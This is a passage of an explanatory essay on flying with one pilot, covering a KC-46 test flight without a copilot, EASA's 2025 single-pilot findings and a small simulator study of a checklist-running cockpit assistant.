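Large military aircraft raise the same issue with less automation. The KC-46 tanker normally flies with a pilot, a copilot and a boom operator, who controls the pipe that refuels other aircraft. On 25 October 2022 the US Air Force flew two sorties over a test range without using a copilot. The reason, according to the 22nd Air Refueling Wing's *McConnell completes KC-46 flight with limited crew*, is that aircraft on the ground are easy targets, and a smaller crew could get them airborne quickly when an attack is coming. A tanker could also carry two small crews that take turns on a long mission. Air Force Times' *KC-46 tanker test puts fuel boom operator, not copilot, in cockpit* (2022) adds that fewer people would be at risk, and that the Air Force did not intend flying without a copilot to become normal practice.

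The crew flew only circuits around the airfield on the first sortie, but completed a whole mission on the second, including taking on fuel and passing it to another aircraft. The boom operator sat in the cockpit with the pilot except when operating the boom to refuel the other aircraft, which requires two large aircraft to fly very close together.

To limit the risk, the Air Force had the crew practise in simulators, kept an instructor pilot on board as a safety observer, and put experts who could help by radio on a second KC-46. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the pilot was never truly alone. The Air Force published no workload scores or error counts. The flights showed that one pilot could handle the tasks when nothing went wrong, but not that the copilot's checks were unnecessary.

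### What Europe's airline regulator found

Airlines have reduced cockpit crews before. Britt and Cain describe a 1980 Boeing study in which airliners with two-person crews had a better safety record than those with three-person crews. The aircraft also differed in design, so crew size may not explain the difference, and Boeing may have had an interest in the result because it was developing two new airliners at the time. The study found that observable tasks filled only about a quarter of each person's time, but that measure would leave out work an observer can't see, such as a pilot quietly checking a colleague.

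For the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a consortium led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR studied two ways to fly with only one pilot at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during part of the flight while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot might handle the whole flight. EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits as the reference, safety equivalent to that of today's two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", even for extended minimum-crew operations. Pilot incapacitation was among its main concerns.

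This finding concerns a lack of proof and does not establish how much more dangerous a reduced crew would be. Manufacturers might still design a new cockpit that passes where current ones do not. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its own work. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in protecting their jobs, told FLYER that the idea had stalled for now.

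An air force can accept a risk that an airline cannot. If a missile is about to hit the airfield, a tanker may be safer in the air with one pilot than on the ground waiting for a copilot. This reasoning applies to emergencies, but it doesn't support removing the copilot from routine flights.

### An assistant for the pilot left alone

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, tested technology of a kind that a new cockpit might need. In their simulator, one pilot had become incapacitated and an engine's oil was overheating. Software worked through the engine-shutdown checklist in that pilot's place, and the other pilot could stop each action during a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds before it. In some runs the other pilot was in the seat, and in others they returned to the cockpit and had to work out what the software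 had done.

Four pilots took part: two military pilots, one private pilot, and one who was both a commercial and a test pilot. They generally liked having the software do the shutdown, but watching it took attention they wanted to give to flying. One complained of trying to follow the computer while also being responsible for the descent. A longer countdown did not solve this, because the pilot looked at it for longer. Spoken updates risked drowning out air traffic control.

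The pilots complained most sharply about how actions were checked. Two pilots would normally confirm the correct engine together before touching a critical switch, but the software acted unless someone stopped it. One pilot felt uneasy because "no one is cross checking". The software also did not set the working engine to maximum continuous power before shutting down the other, so the aircraft began to drift below its assigned altitude. Another pilot would have overruled the checklist and left the overheating engine running.

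The assistant had taken over the colleague's tasks, but the remaining pilot now had to supervise it and no longer had a colleague to question the pilot's own decisions. Because its evidence comes from interviews with four participants, the study can suggest design problems but can't establish how common they would be. It also had no two-pilot crew for comparison. A fuller test would plant mistakes in both the checklist and the pilot's plan, then compare how many pilots catch when working with a colleague and when working with an assistant.
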